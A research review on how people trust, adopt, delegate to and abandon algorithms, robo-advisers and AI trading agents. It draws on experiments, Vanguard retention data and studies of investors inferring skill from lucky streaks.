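Similar shares of participants chose the algorithm in the two experiments, 38% in Sweden and 40% in Germany. Filiz and colleagues interpreted the German result as aversion to algorithms because they compared it with the 100% that would have maximized earnings. Holzmeister and colleagues interpreted the Swedish result as a preference for algorithms because even fewer participants delegated to human professionals. In both experiments, most people kept the decisions for themselves.

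The Swedish figures may well understate how many people would delegate in ordinary life. Participants had already made all 25 decisions when they were offered the chance to delegate, so delegating saved them no work, and saving work is a large part of an agent's appeal.

The word "aversion" also shouldn't be applied directly to trading agents. In the German experiment, nobody could beat the robo-adviser because the researchers had built the best answer into it. An AI trading agent's skill is unproven, so a customer who declines to fund one may have judged the evidence correctly.

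### When the human is an expert

The preference in Sweden for algorithms over finance professionals is hard to reconcile with Önkal's finding that people lean towards experts. One possible explanation is that Holzmeister and colleagues told clients the algorithm would maximize their expected profit at whatever level of risk they chose, but gave no such assurance about the professional's competence. Clients also responded to the professional's incentives, since tying the professional's pay to the client's raised delegation by 9 percentage points. An algorithm in an experiment has no pay at stake, but a broker's AI agent may lack that advantage if customers suspect that the broker earns more when they trade more.

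Niszczota and Kaszás (2020), in *Robo-investment aversion*, came closer to separating beliefs about skill from a dislike of algorithms. They showed 705 Americans past stock prices and offered them a choice of forecaster. One option was a group of people with investment knowledge, and the other was a neural network trained on the same prices. Participants would double their pay if they picked the more accurate one. They split almost evenly, with 52% choosing the algorithm. (In an experiment by Germann and Merkle, a similar 56% initially chose an algorithm over a human fund manager.)

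Niszczota and Kaszás then told another 743 people that the humans and the network had performed about equally well. This time only 43% chose the algorithm. A formula from Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, helps to explain why equal performance might make the algorithm less popular. It expresses how much better a person rates a human's work than an algorithm's as

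k(μₕ − μₐ) + (cₐ − cₕ).

μₕ and μₐ are the average abilities the person expects of humans and algorithms, and cₕ and cₐ are how much they dislike using each. The factor k lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the evidence about the work becomes clearer. If someone expects humans to do 10 points better and dislikes using algorithms more by the equivalent of 2 points, then the human's advantage is 5 + 2 = 7 points when k is 0.5. Clearer evidence that cuts k to 0.1 reduces the advantage to 1 + 2 = 3 points, and perfect evidence reduces it to the 2 points that come from dislike.

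Some people in the group of 705 probably disliked the network mildly but chose it because they expected it to be more accurate. News that the network and the humans performed equally well removed that reason. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only the earlier group could earn a bonus for picking the better forecaster. Niszczota and Kaszás also told the later group that accuracy might differ between industries, so participants could still believe that one forecaster was more skilled. When participants explained their choices, those who picked the algorithm used the word "bias" eleven times as often as those who picked the humans, who wrote more about knowledge and experience.

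The table orders the choices by how many people took the algorithm.

| Experiment | Alternative to the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues, air passengers | Another participant | 88% |
| Logg and colleagues, body weight | Another participant | 75% |
| Logg and colleagues, air passengers | Oneself | 66% |
| Niszczota and Kaszás, stock prices | Knowledgeable people | 52% |
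| Niszczota and Kaszás, equal performance | Knowledgeable people | 43% |
| Filiz and colleagues, portfolios | Oneself | 40% |
| Holzmeister and colleagues, portfolios | Oneself | 38% |

The alternative to the algorithm explains much of this variation, but 66% and 38% are far apart for two experiments in which people could rely on themselves. Logg's participants chose before seeing the problem, while the Swedish clients chose after finishing all their work. People may become attached to decisions they have already made. If so, customers would be more likely to accept an agent when opening their first brokerage account than after building a portfolio themselves. No experiment described here varied the timing, so this is a guess.

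### Objective tasks and moral ones

Another common explanation is that people accept algorithms for tasks that seem objective, such as analyzing data, and reject them for tasks that seem to depend on taste or intuition. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found this pattern in four online experiments with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. Describing a task as more objective also raised trust in algorithms. That would matter for trading agents, because a broker can present stock picking as either calculation or judgment.

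Other experiments don't fit the pattern. Predicting romantic attraction is highly subjective, yet labeling advice as an algorithm's increased people's reliance on it as much as it did for estimating body weight. Logg's human advisers were strangers, though, and people might prefer a friend's view of a blind date to a stranger's or an algorithm's.

In March 2025, Antoniou tested the explanation that people distrust algorithms on subjective matters. 349 people in Britain judged five answers to economics questions, earning 50 pence per correct judgment. Some questions had clear mathematical answers and others required judgment about policy. Participants read that the answers came from economists or from AI chatbots, or read nothing about the source, but the answers were the same in every case. Antoniou found no significant difference by source on either kind of question.

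This is weaker evidence of indifference than it may sound. Each comparison involved only about 135 people. For the mathematical questions, an equivalence test ruled out differences larger than 1.5 "net votes" (answers judged right minus answers judged wrong). Changing one verdict moves that score by 2, so the test could not rule out a bias of up to 15 percentage points in the share of answers accepted. The policy questions had correct answers that most economists agreed on, so they were less subjective than questions of taste. Judging an answer one can read is also much easier than deciding whether to let its author trade.

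In three studies with 2,380 people in total, Niszczota and Kaszás asked whether a fund manager or a computer algorithm should be allowed to decide which companies to exclude from a portfolio or, in one case, to buy more heavily. Participants rated the algorithm's authority lower than the manager's by 0.25, 0.58 and 0.81 standard deviations. The researchers had predicted a larger gap for morally controversial industries than for ordinary ones, but it was smaller (0.47 against 0.74).

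Moral content did no better at explaining people's choice of forecaster. In the study with a bonus, 48% chose the algorithm for controversial stocks and 57% for ordinary ones. The difference disappeared in the study that equalized performance and was not significant when the two studies were pooled.

The result depended on the question. Participants objected to algorithms when asked who should have the authority to decide, but split about evenly when asked whose forecast they wanted to bet on. An agent that trades at its own discretion both forecasts and decides, so the ratings of authority may better predict how people will react to it. But those ratings were hypothetical and participants had nothing at stake, and people often use products they say they disapprove of.

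### Cost and blame

Holzmeister and colleagues also asked clients who wanted to delegate to state the most they would pay to do so, up to 50 kronor. A computer then drew a random price, and the delegation went ahead only if the client's offer was higher. This rule gives people no reason to understate what delegation is worth to them. The average offer was 34.8 kronor for the algorithm, 33.3 for the professional with matching pay and 31.3 for the professional on a flat fee. These differences could easily be due to chance.

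So the type of manager affected whether people delegated, but not detectably how much they would pay. But only 148 clients made an offer, all of whom liked the manager enough to delegate. Neither this experiment nor the choices between forecasters set a lower fee for the algorithm, so a difference in fees can't explain why their results conflict. Lower fees could still matter a lot to real customers, who usually pay much less for automated management.

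People might also delegate to have someone to blame for a loss, which would favor human managers if people find them easier to blame than an algorithm. In the Swedish experiment, people who said they tend to shift blame were more likely to delegate, by 4.5 percentage points overall for each standard deviation increase in this tendency. The results gave no sign that people find an algorithm harder to blame. The increase was about the same for the algorithm (5.3 points) and the flat-fee professional (5.7 points), although only the latter was statistically significant on its own.

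Filiz and colleagues tested responsibility more directly. Half of the students made decisions that determined another student's pay, and knew that this student would learn who was responsible and could demand an explanation. They delegated 39.7% of decisions to an adviser that was always right, compared with 40.9% among students whose decisions determined their own pay, even though delegating would have been easy to defend. They took more care over the decisions they kept, finding the best portfolio 41% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group.

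Trust predicted delegation much better than blame did. Delegation to the Swedish algorithm was 17 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of trust in algorithms. But Holzmeister and colleagues asked about trust after clients had chosen, so some may have reported more trust to justify their choice.

### Differences between people and the effect of a first encounter

An average near 50% can mean that most people are indifferent or that opposing preferences cancel out. *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021) investigated this with 103 American participants, who each played four investment games, two with a human fund manager and two with an algorithm. In each of 24 rounds, they forecast the fund's return, decided whether to invest, and saw the result. The researchers matched the funds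 so that the human's and the algorithm's returns were almost identical.

On average, participants invested about equally often with humans and algorithms. But 45 invested more often with the humans, 46 more often with the algorithms, and only 12 equally often. Fenneman and colleagues conclude that people range from averse to algorithms to appreciative of them. Some of this spread must be noise. The difference between a participant's two investment rates had a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, and it would have been about 10 if everyone had decided each round by tossing a coin. Participants weren't tossing coins, and those who said they trusted computers leaned somewhat towards the algorithms, so the differences aren't all chance. But many of the 91 who leaned one way may have had no lasting preference.

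The real leanings had two sources, which resemble the beliefs and dislikes in Antoniou's formula. Some participants predicted lower returns from one kind of manager. Others required a higher predicted return before they would invest with one kind than with the other. Fenneman and colleagues call this required minimum a trust threshold. For example, someone might expect 0.5% from both managers but require only 0.3% from a human and 0.8% from an algorithm, so they would invest only with the human. The two tendencies were unrelated, so a person's low expectations of algorithms don't help predict their threshold.

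Better performance figures could help correct under-trust in people who think that agents trade badly, by changing their expectations. They would do less for people who already expect good returns but find the agent too unfamiliar to rely on.

Familiarity seems to affect the threshold for choosing an algorithm. Participants whose first manager was an algorithm later demanded less of algorithms relative to humans, and invested with algorithms more often, than those who started with a human. The order was effectively random, so the first encounter probably caused the difference. Better results did not, since the returns matched. The study lasted about half an hour and the stakes were small, so the effect may not last, but a broker could conceivably increase customers' reliance on an agent just by introducing it first. This would improve calibration only if the extra reliance was warranted.

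### What people would hand to an agent in 2026

All of these experiments used a program with a narrow job, except Antoniou's, in which chatbots supplied answers but took no action. Recent evidence about agents that act comes from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), which reports an April to July 2026 survey of 289 American adults who had used AI. For one everyday task in each of nine areas of life, participants said how much they would want an AI system to do if it could do the whole task.

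Respondents rated how much of a task they would hand over, from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). Personal finance averaged 2.07, in the middle of the nine areas, which ranged from 1.51 for mental health to 2.40 for travel. But opinions about finance were unusually divided. About 17% of respondents would hand over the entire task, a larger share than in any area except communication and travel. Another 19% would hand over none of it, and only mental health had a larger share.

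Across all areas, people trusted a human worker more than an AI agent (3.41 against 3.02 on a five-point scale) and trusted a human and an AI working together about as much as the human alone. This matches the experiments with a human specialist better than those with a stranger. After Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for respondents' other answers, those who trusted the agent one point more wanted 0.47 points more automation. Expecting to save money had a much smaller association, 0.07 points. Worry about privacy was as high for finance as for mental health, but it had no association with the desire to delegate after the adjustment.

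These respondents seem much keener to delegate than the chatbot users studied by Bilal and colleagues, who asked the AI to act in only 0.3% of American finance conversations. Much of the difference probably comes from the question. Wheeler's respondents imagined a system that could do the whole job, whereas people using a chatbot in 2025 mostly knew that it couldn't. The survey also drew people who tended to like and use AI, with 62% feeling positive about it and 54% using language models at least daily.

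No one in the survey considered letting an agent invest, either. The five finance tasks were analyzing financial reports, combining account information, managing subscriptions, budgeting and monitoring credit. Canceling or renewing a subscription came closest to moving money, and a mistake there might cost $15 a month. Someone who would happily delegate that may feel differently about an agent that can put $5,000 into options.

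## Who takes up robo-advice and who stays with it

Wheeler's survey respondents risked nothing by saying they would hand their finances to an AI, but clients of robo-advisers have handed over real savings, sometimes hundreds of thousands of dollars. A few firms have let researchers see who signed up, what changed and who left. Robo-advisers have much less discretion than today's agents, but these records show what people do when their own money is at stake.

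### What a client gives up at sign-up

Vanguard, the American fund company, runs a "hybrid" service in which an algorithm manages the portfolio and a human adviser handles everything else. Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues (2025), in *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*, describe how a client joined between 2014 and 2018:

1. The client answered questions about age, income, wealth, investment horizon and preferences. This cost some privacy.
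2. The algorithm wrote a financial plan with a goal such as retirement, a cash-flow forecast and the probability of reaching the goal. It also chose the portfolio, so the client no longer decided how much to hold in shares.
3. The client booked a call with a human adviser, who explained the plan and completed the enrollment.
4. The algorithm took over the trading. The client gave up the say over individual trades and paid a yearly fee, which Rossi and Utkus (2020), in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, put at 0.30% or less. On $500,000 that is up to $1,500.

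Clients could still leave whenever they liked.

The service's advice was less personal than its questionnaire might suggest. About 96% of clients ended up on two of its five "glide paths", which are schedules for the mix of shares and bonds. The service also put 97% of their money into the company's own products. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) lists misaligned incentives among the risks of digital advice, and the use of in-house products is an obvious place to look for them. These funds were cheap, though, costing an average of 0.09% a year.

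*Agentic AI* (2026) explains that European law prescribes how a provider must ask about a client's tolerance for risk and turn the answers into a recommendation. Clients may still accept the first option they see. The paper cites a 2021 study by Bräuer in which investors who had previously held only shares stayed at a platform's default of 50% shares. First-time users were the least likely to change the default. Accepting a default, even one that halves a client's exposure to the stock market, is therefore weak evidence of how much the client trusts the algorithm.

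### Stated intentions and real money

Much of the research on robo-advice measures whether people say they would trust or use it. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) measures both trust and investment behavior in an experiment. Neither differed between a human adviser and a robo-adviser called FinBot, although participants thought the human slightly more dependable. According to the paper, people might still favor a human if the money were their own.

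Investors' stated opinions probably have little effect on how they invest. In Rational Reminder's *Episode 336*, a podcast interview, Stephen Utkus described a regular survey of about 2,000 Vanguard investors, whose answers his team linked to their accounts. An investor who expected stocks to return one percentage point more over the next year held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks, while a standard model of portfolio choice predicts five points or more. Utkus attributes this small difference to taxes, hassle and people having other things to do.

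Those investors reported beliefs about the stock market, not an algorithm, but the same obstacles can keep people who trust a robo-adviser from opening an account with one. A rise in average trust from 3 to 4 on a five-point survey scale is therefore a poor predictor of how many people will sign up.

### Who adopts and what changes for them

The most detailed record of adoption comes from India, where a broker gave its clients a free portfolio optimizer in July 2015. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) tracks its use until early 2017. The tool loaded a client's current shares, could add up to 15 others, and used three years of daily prices to find the weights with the best Sharpe ratio. It then listed the necessary trades, which the client could place with one click. Unlike Vanguard's service, it had no standing authority to trade.

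Adopters and non-adopters had similar backgrounds but behaved differently.

| Average over the study period | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Share of men | 71% | 71% |
| Logins | 658 | 433 |
| Trades | 186 | 122 |
| Return of purchased shares over three months, relative to the market | −2.55% | −3.60% |

The people who tried the tool already traded more often than those who didn't, and had more money with the broker. Both groups traded poorly, but those who tried the tool did slightly better. This seems to contradict RIA Intel's *Robo-Advisors Appeal Most to Investors Afraid of Getting Ripped Off*, a trade-press summary of a study in which users of robo-advisers had lower financial literacy. The products may explain the difference, since an optimizer for individual shares appeals to people who like picking shares, and a service that buys funds for its clients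 appeals to people who don't want to pick their own investments.

The Indian tool's effects depended on how many stocks users held before they adopted it. Those with one or two stocks roughly doubled that number, and the volatility of their portfolios fell the most. Investors with fewer than five stocks also earned better returns afterwards. Those with more than ten slightly reduced the number they held, traded more and paid more in fees, but their average performance did not improve.

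Three common biases weakened in all groups: selling winners more readily than losers, buying whatever had recently risen, and concentrating trades on the best and worst performers in the portfolio. Some of this decline is mechanical, since the optimizer's trades don't have these biases.

Comparing the same people before and after they used the tool can mislead, because someone may open it after deciding to overhaul their portfolio anyway. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore used the broker's phone records from certain days when its human advisers called clients to promote the tool. The researchers compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who didn't pick up, and the results held. This is a clear improvement but not quite a random experiment, because the first group contains only people who agreed to try the tool, while the second includes some who would have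 refused.

Trying the tool also did not mean relying on it, since the median user opened it once. Of roughly 2,000 requests a week, about 1,200 came from first-time users, and requests peaked when the broker ran marketing campaigns. Someone who clicks once after a phone call from their adviser counts as an adopter, but may trust the adviser more than the algorithm.

The findings are somewhat different for a service meant for ongoing use. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* summarizes research on a robo-adviser that sent investors alerts but left the decision to them. The alerts made investors more likely to rebalance, and those who did usually followed the recommendation. Fully automatic rebalancing would have earned only slightly more. Morningstar's *Goodbye Human*, apparently about the same research, reports that employees who used the service moved 9% more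 into shares and that systematic rebalancing added 2% to 3% to their returns. Smaller portfolios gained more.

Users logged in more often after adopting either this service or the Indian one. So adopting an algorithm doesn't necessarily make clients less attentive, at least when they still have to approve the trades.

### Advisers assigned almost at random

Staying with a robo-adviser is a better measure of reliance than trying one, because the client keeps deciding not to leave. It is hard to study what makes clients stay, because those who choose more human support probably differ from those who don't. Greig and colleagues avoided this problem at Vanguard, where a scheduling system matched each new client with an adviser who happened to be free for the first call.

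They sorted advisers into two groups by the share of their clients who stayed. For each client, they calculated the adviser's retention rate from the adviser's other clients, so that the client's own departure couldn't lower it. Clients of the two groups had similar wealth, portfolios and earlier returns, and differed only slightly in age, sex and time with Vanguard. Advisers had almost no influence on the portfolio, so any difference in who stayed came from something other than investment results.

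After three years, 90.6% of clients with high-retention advisers were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of clients with low-retention advisers. The monthly quit rates below come from the regressions in the 2025 version of the paper.

| Clients' recent experience | Low-retention adviser | High-retention adviser | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All months | 0.473% | 0.346% | 27% |
| Last month's return not negative | 0.447% | 0.345% | 23% |
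| Last month's return negative | 0.584% | 0.353% | 40% |
| Average return since joining not negative | 0.442% | 0.335% | 24% |
| Average return since joining negative | 0.620% | 0.432% | 30% |

A separate survival analysis estimates the overall reduction at 25%. High-retention advisers made the most difference after losses. After a losing month, about 5.8 in 1,000 clients of low-retention advisers left, compared with 3.5 in 1,000 clients of high-retention advisers, whose quit rate hardly rose. But the quit rate among high-retention advisers' clients rose by almost a third when their average return since joining was negative.

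These clients are not typical of people who try an AI agent. On average they were 64 and kept about $758,000 in the service, and they had managed their own investments before. *Algorithmic Aversion and Robo-Advisors* (Rossi, 2023) reports that only clients with more than $500,000 got their own adviser. Someone with $1,700 in an agentic account has much less to lose and can leave with much less thought.

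### Dislike, pessimism and uncertainty

People may avoid or stop using an algorithm for different reasons, which call for different remedies. *Algorithm Aversion* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the Vanguard study, divides algorithm aversion into three parts. Dislike is a continuing discomfort with the algorithm, however well it performs. Pessimism is a low initial expectation of its returns. Uncertainty is a lack of confidence in that expectation, which makes the client react strongly to new results.

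In the simplest version of their model, a client quits if

φ − (1 − s)m − sy + ξ ≥ 0.

Here m is how much more the client first expected to earn from the service than elsewhere, and y is the return they got. The client combines the two, giving y a weight s that grows with their uncertainty. φ measures the client's dislike of the service, as the margin by which it has to beat the alternative before staying is worthwhile. The last term, ξ, stands for random influences on the decision.

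Suppose two clients dislike the algorithm equally, and each needs it to beat the alternative by 1% to stay. Both expected an advantage of 3%, but the service trailed by 5%. If we ignore the random term, a client who gives this result a weight (s) of 0.2 now expects an advantage of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4% and stays. A less certain client, with an s of 0.5, now expects −1% and leaves.

Uncertainty is the easiest part to isolate because it determines how much more often clients quit after bad results. In the 2023 version, clients of low-retention advisers quit 0.136 percentage points more often in the month after a market fall, while clients of high-retention advisers quit only 0.013 points more often. Greig and colleagues concluded that high-retention advisers removed about 90% of the uncertainty.

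That figure depends heavily on the definition of bad results. The 2025 regressions imply a 94% reduction if bad means one losing month, but 46% if it means a negative average return since joining. The 46% reduction is only weakly significant.

Dislike and pessimism are harder to separate because both make people quit even in good times. The better advisers cut quitting in good months by 23% (from 0.369% to 0.283% in the 2023 data), which could reflect less dislike or less pessimism. Greig and colleagues reasoned that pessimism must fade as clients see actual results, so any remaining gap among long-standing clients should reflect dislike. That gap was 21%, almost as large as the gap for all clients, which suggested that dislike mattered more.

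This argument holds only if long-standing clients have mostly finished learning about the service. That looked plausible in the paper's 2023 version, where bad markets had no statistically significant effect on how often they quit. But in the 2025 version, long-standing clients of low-retention advisers quit 0.139 points more often after a losing month, nearly the same as the 0.157 points for newer clients. The paper still concludes that long-standing clients react less whatever their adviser, but its estimates show this clearly only for clients of high-retention advisers.

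The later version no longer estimates pessimism. It assumes that every client initially expects the service to beat self-directed investing by 0.21% a month, which was the average in the data. So the study hasn't shown that pessimism is unimportant, and its model doesn't cover investors who start out believing that algorithms trade badly.

After setting pessimism aside, Greig and colleagues estimate the other two parts by finding the values that best reproduce how many clients stayed in each of the first 15 months. Clients of high-retention advisers started out as confident as if they had already watched the service for 235 months (about 20 years), compared with 140 months (about 12 years) for clients of low-retention advisers. High-retention advisers also made being enrolled more pleasant, by as much as an extra return of 0.3% a year would, which roughly equals the fee.

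Moving from a low-retention to a high-retention adviser benefits a client as much as a one-time gift of 9.6% of their initial wealth. The added pleasantness alone would be worth 8.9%, and the added confidence alone 0.4%.

The model may understate how strongly people react to a recent loss. Clients start with so much confidence in the model that one month in which the service trails by 3% should lower their expected advantage only from 0.21% to about 0.19% a month, even with a low-retention adviser. Under the model's quitting formula, this would raise the quit rate by roughly 20%, because the lost advantage adds up over an average of 15 more years of investing. In the data, the quit rate was 31% higher after a losing month, even though most losing months were probably milder than the 3% example. The gap is only suggestive, because the 31% is a rough estimate and some of those clients had probably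 had earlier losses too.

The estimates also imply that clients with low-retention advisers valued being enrolled as much as an extra return of nearly 5% a year. Greig and colleagues suggest that these clients may value tax planning and other services, or expect better returns than the record supports. Inertia could also explain the result, because the model leaves out the effort of closing an account. A client who never gets around to it therefore looks the same as one who values the service.

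### What the human contributes

The paper's title changed, with good reason, from *Algorithm Aversion* to *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation*. Every client in the comparison had a human adviser, so the study measures the effect of having a better adviser rather than the effect of having one at all. Greig and colleagues acknowledge that good advisers might keep clients just as well if humans also chose the portfolios.

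Still, their records show that the better advisers spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115, and that the extra time came from meetings the advisers arranged themselves. Low-retention advisers' clients had more contact than the others only when markets were bad, which was apparently too late to keep some of them. These clients also spent more time on the service's website, 467 minutes a year compared with 401.

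This fits the idea that good advisers provide information early, so that a later loss surprises clients less. The exit interviews also support this idea. Of all clients who left, 29% wanted to manage their own money and 6% disagreed with the investment philosophy. Both reasons were more common among clients of low-retention advisers, while clients of high-retention advisers more often mentioned costs and performance. Those who left low-retention advisers were also 50% more likely to keep investing with Vanguard on their own. They seem to have lost faith in the service, or never gained it, while still trusting the company.

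But the scheduling system only determined which adviser each client got, not how much time they spent together. Advisers who call clients more often may also be warmer or explain things more clearly, so a bad adviser who added 18 minutes a year to each client's meetings might achieve nothing.

In the model, most of the benefit comes from how it feels to be enrolled, so reassurance is the better explanation if the model is right. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, which studies investment advice that a human and an AI produce together. The benefit to customers came largely from the human's presence, which made the advice more emotionally appealing.

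Nobody has tested whether clients in these settings mainly want someone to hold responsible. The Swedish experiment described earlier offers little support for the idea, because people who tend to shift blame were about as drawn to an algorithm as to a professional on a flat fee. A Vanguard client also can't fairly blame the adviser for a portfolio the adviser didn't choose, though clients may do so anyway.

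Calibration depends heavily on whether the human adviser supplies information or reassurance. Information about how a service works helps clients judge whether to stay, while reassurance keeps them there whether the service is good or bad. Vanguard's advised clients earned more on average than its self-directed ones, so persuading them to stay probably helped them. Reassuring users of a trading agent with no proven ability would lead them to trust it too much. A firm that collects a yearly fee benefits from keeping clients in either case.

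### Why uptake is a poor measure of trust

Suppose 30% of a bank's customers have heard of its robo-adviser, half of those find the fee acceptable, and 40% of those trust the algorithm. If everyone who meets all three conditions signs up, uptake is 6%. Uptake would also be 6% at a second bank where only 12% of customers had heard of the service, half of those accepted the fee, and all of those trusted the algorithm. Adoption rates can therefore be the same whether a bank's main problem is trust or advertising.

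Fees alone can keep people from taking up robo-advice even when their trust in it is perfectly calibrated. An investor with $500,000 who correctly believes that a service would add $1,000 a year to their returns should refuse to pay $1,500 for it. Existing clients who leave because of the fees may have made the same calculation.

High uptake is also an ambiguous sign of trust. According to RIA Intel, robo-advice appeals to people who fear that a human adviser will cheat them. Such people may think the algorithm is mediocre and still choose it, mainly because they distrust human advisers.

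Industry totals are an even worse measure of adoption, because they count dollars and rise with the stock market. D'Acunto and colleagues give figures for three American firms at the end of 2017. Betterment managed about $12 billion for 306,000 customers, or about $39,000 each, and Wealthfront about $9 billion for 171,000, or about $53,000 each. Personal Capital managed $4 billion for only 11,300 customers, or about $354,000 each, so its average customer added as much to the industry total as nine average Betterment customers.

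## How trust grows after a good run

The recorded decision for Vanguard's clients was whether to stay. People who use an AI agent have more to decide, because most seem to start with a trial sum. Every week they can add money, let the agent make bigger trades or change nothing, and their main evidence is how the account has done so far.

### From a gain to a larger stake

Suppose a user puts $1,700 into an agentic account and caps each trade at $200. A good run could turn into trust, and trust into reliance, like this:

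1. The user sees a gain. After six weeks the account is up 8%, or $136.
2. The user infers skill. The balance doesn't separate the agent's choices from a rising market, so the agent gets credit for the whole 8%.
3. The user adds money. A transfer of $3,300 brings the account to $5,136.
4. The user loosens the limits. The cap goes up to $1,000 a trade, and perhaps the agent may now buy options too.

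Six weeks of returns are almost no evidence of skill, yet a single trade can now put five times as much money at risk. Each step toward this point looks reasonable to someone who has taken the one before.

The timing of the deposit also matters. If the agent now loses 8%, the account falls to $4,725. The agent's own record is down only 0.6%, but the user has lost $275 of the $5,000 they put in, because the balance was much larger during the loss than during the gain.

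People don't always complete this sequence. In the Vanguard survey that Utkus described, investors who became more optimistic about stocks bought only slightly more of them, so a user could easily be impressed by an agent and never make the transfer.

No published study appears to have measured whether people deposit more into agentic accounts, or relax their limits, after gains. Robinhood's $250 million total can't answer this because it combines new accounts, new deposits and market gains. A broker could find out fairly easily by comparing customers who gave the same model the same instruction at the same time. Their returns would still differ, as they did across Wang's repeated runs, and the broker could treat the differences as luck. If customers with higher returns then deposited more, they would be responding to chance. The existing evidence on each step comes from other settings, and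 most of it from students playing for small sums.

### Paying for predictions of coin flips

The second step, inferring skill from gains, is the easiest to test, because researchers can set up a task in which skill is impossible. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2014) had 378 students in Thailand and Singapore bet on five coin flips. The students supplied the coins, and a different volunteer flipped each time. Every student also had five numbered envelopes, each with a prediction for one flip. They could pay 10 tokens (less than 20 US cents) to open an envelope before betting, or open it for free after the flip.

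The researchers had divided the predictions so that in each round about half the students would see a correct one, however the coin landed. Half of those would see another correct one in the next round, and so on. After four flips, 23 students had seen four correct predictions in a row.

Powdthavee and Riyanto excluded the 55 students who bought a prediction before seeing any results. Among the rest, about 9% of those whose first prediction had been right paid for the second. Of those who had seen four correct predictions, 43% paid for the fifth. The share stayed between 1% and 4% among students with mixed results. Most buyers bet on the predicted outcome, and in the last three rounds they staked 27% to 51% more than non-buyers. Students who did well on a statistics test were about as susceptible as the others.

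The 43% comes from 23 people at most, so the steady rise from round to round is more convincing than the figure. Some of the buying may have been sensible. Suppose a student thinks there is a 1% chance that the experimenters have a trick that makes every prediction right. Four correct predictions are 16 times as likely with the trick as without it, so after seeing four, the student should put the chance of a trick at about 14%. The next prediction then has a 57% chance of being right, and buying it pays off on average for anyone who bets more than about 72 tokens, well within the 300 that students in Singapore started with.

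If this is why people bought, explaining where the predictions came from should stop them. Powdthavee, Riyanto and Zhang (2024) tested this in *When Transparency Fails* with 750 students in Singapore. Under the original procedure, 27% paid after three correct predictions and 36% after four. Among those who first saw a diagram of how the researchers divided the predictions, 12% paid after three and 16% after four.

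That is encouraging, but only 44 students across the experiment's four groups, or about 11 per group, saw four correct predictions. The paper concludes that the explanation eliminated the effect of a streak, but its coefficients for the fourth round imply that the effect only fell by half, from 18 percentage points to 9.

People who use an agent are more like the students who saw no diagram, because they see their own account do well but not the accounts where a similar agent lost money.

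### Experts, coins and AI models

In an experiment by Huber, Kirchler and Stöckl (2010), which Powdthavee and Riyanto describe, participants could decline to gamble, bet on a computer's coin flips themselves, or pay an "expert" whose choices were random. Those who paid for an expert tended to pick one who had recently been successful. This is the hot-hand belief, the expectation that someone on a winning run will keep winning. Seeing skill in a winning run is easier to justify in investing than in coin flips. Participants who bet for themselves showed the opposite tendency, the gambler's fallacy, betting less on heads the more often heads had come up.

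People expected a random run to continue when they credited it to somebody's judgment, but to reverse when they credited it to a coin. The evidence that they expected an expert's run to continue is a little weaker than it looks. Participants paid an extra fee whenever they hired a new expert, so some may have stayed with a winner to save money.

A follow-up, *Hot hand and gambler's fallacy in teams* (Stöckl, Huber and colleagues, 2015), found that groups were as prone to both fallacies as individuals but relied significantly less on the useless experts. Talking to someone before adding money may therefore help, though perhaps without improving anyone's understanding of chance.

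An AI agent is a machine that appears to exercise judgment, so people might treat its record like an expert's or like a series of coin flips. To test this, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, recruited 900 people online and analyzed the answers of 810. Everyone saw the same 24 records, each showing eight outcomes marked as successes or failures. Participants were told that the records came from an AI model's stock predictions, a person's stock predictions or rolls of a die against a hidden threshold. For each record, they decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success.

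| Stated source | How much more often people counted on success after a mostly successful record |
|---|---|
| Human forecaster | 61 percentage points |
| AI model | 56 percentage points |
| Die | 30 percentage points |

People react to an AI's record much as they react to a human's. A simple comparison showed no significant difference between the two, but a regression that used every answer showed a slightly stronger reaction to the human's record.

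A record deserved the most attention when the task was rolling a die. If each threshold from one to six was equally likely, six successes in eight rolls meant that the next roll had about a 70% chance of success, and two successes meant about 30%. Eight guesses at tomorrow's stock price, each based on five days of prices, mostly reflect luck. People therefore reacted least to the most informative records. But the question only allowed a yes or no, so someone who gave the AI a 51% chance of success looks the same as someone who gave it 90%. The experiment shows that people used the AI's record as a guide, but it can't show how much skill they saw in it.

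People also did not react specifically to hot streaks. Herold and colleagues compared records with the same number of successes and found that the timing of those successes, early or late, made almost no difference for the AI or the human. With the die, people expected recent successes to reverse. If investors think the same way, an agent that won in ten scattered months out of twelve may impress a user as much as one that finished the year with ten winning months in a row.

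The researchers arranged the outcomes so that the most common answers were mostly right for some participants, the lucky group, and mostly wrong for others. Participants then chose between an AI and a human as the source of one last record. Of those who had been judging AI records, 65% of the lucky group chose the AI again, compared with 47% of the unlucky group. Among those who had been judging human records, luck increased the share who chose the human again by a similar amount. The experiment is a small-stakes version of a user keeping an agent after doing well with it by chance.

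### Where the money goes

The classic evidence that money follows returns comes from mutual funds. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) cites Sirri and Tufano (1998) as finding that only the very best performers attract new money. A fund gains much more by reaching the top of the ranking than by climbing from the bottom to the middle. A company with two funds that alternate between first and last place should therefore attract more money than a company with two average funds, even if all four earn the same over time. The same would be true of companies that offer trading agents, if their customers behave like fund investors.

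Fund flows show which funds people pick, but not whether people invest more after their own investment has done well. Choosing last year's best fund may also do little harm. Apesteguia and colleagues point out that if performance doesn't persist, that fund is no worse than any other, apart from high fees.

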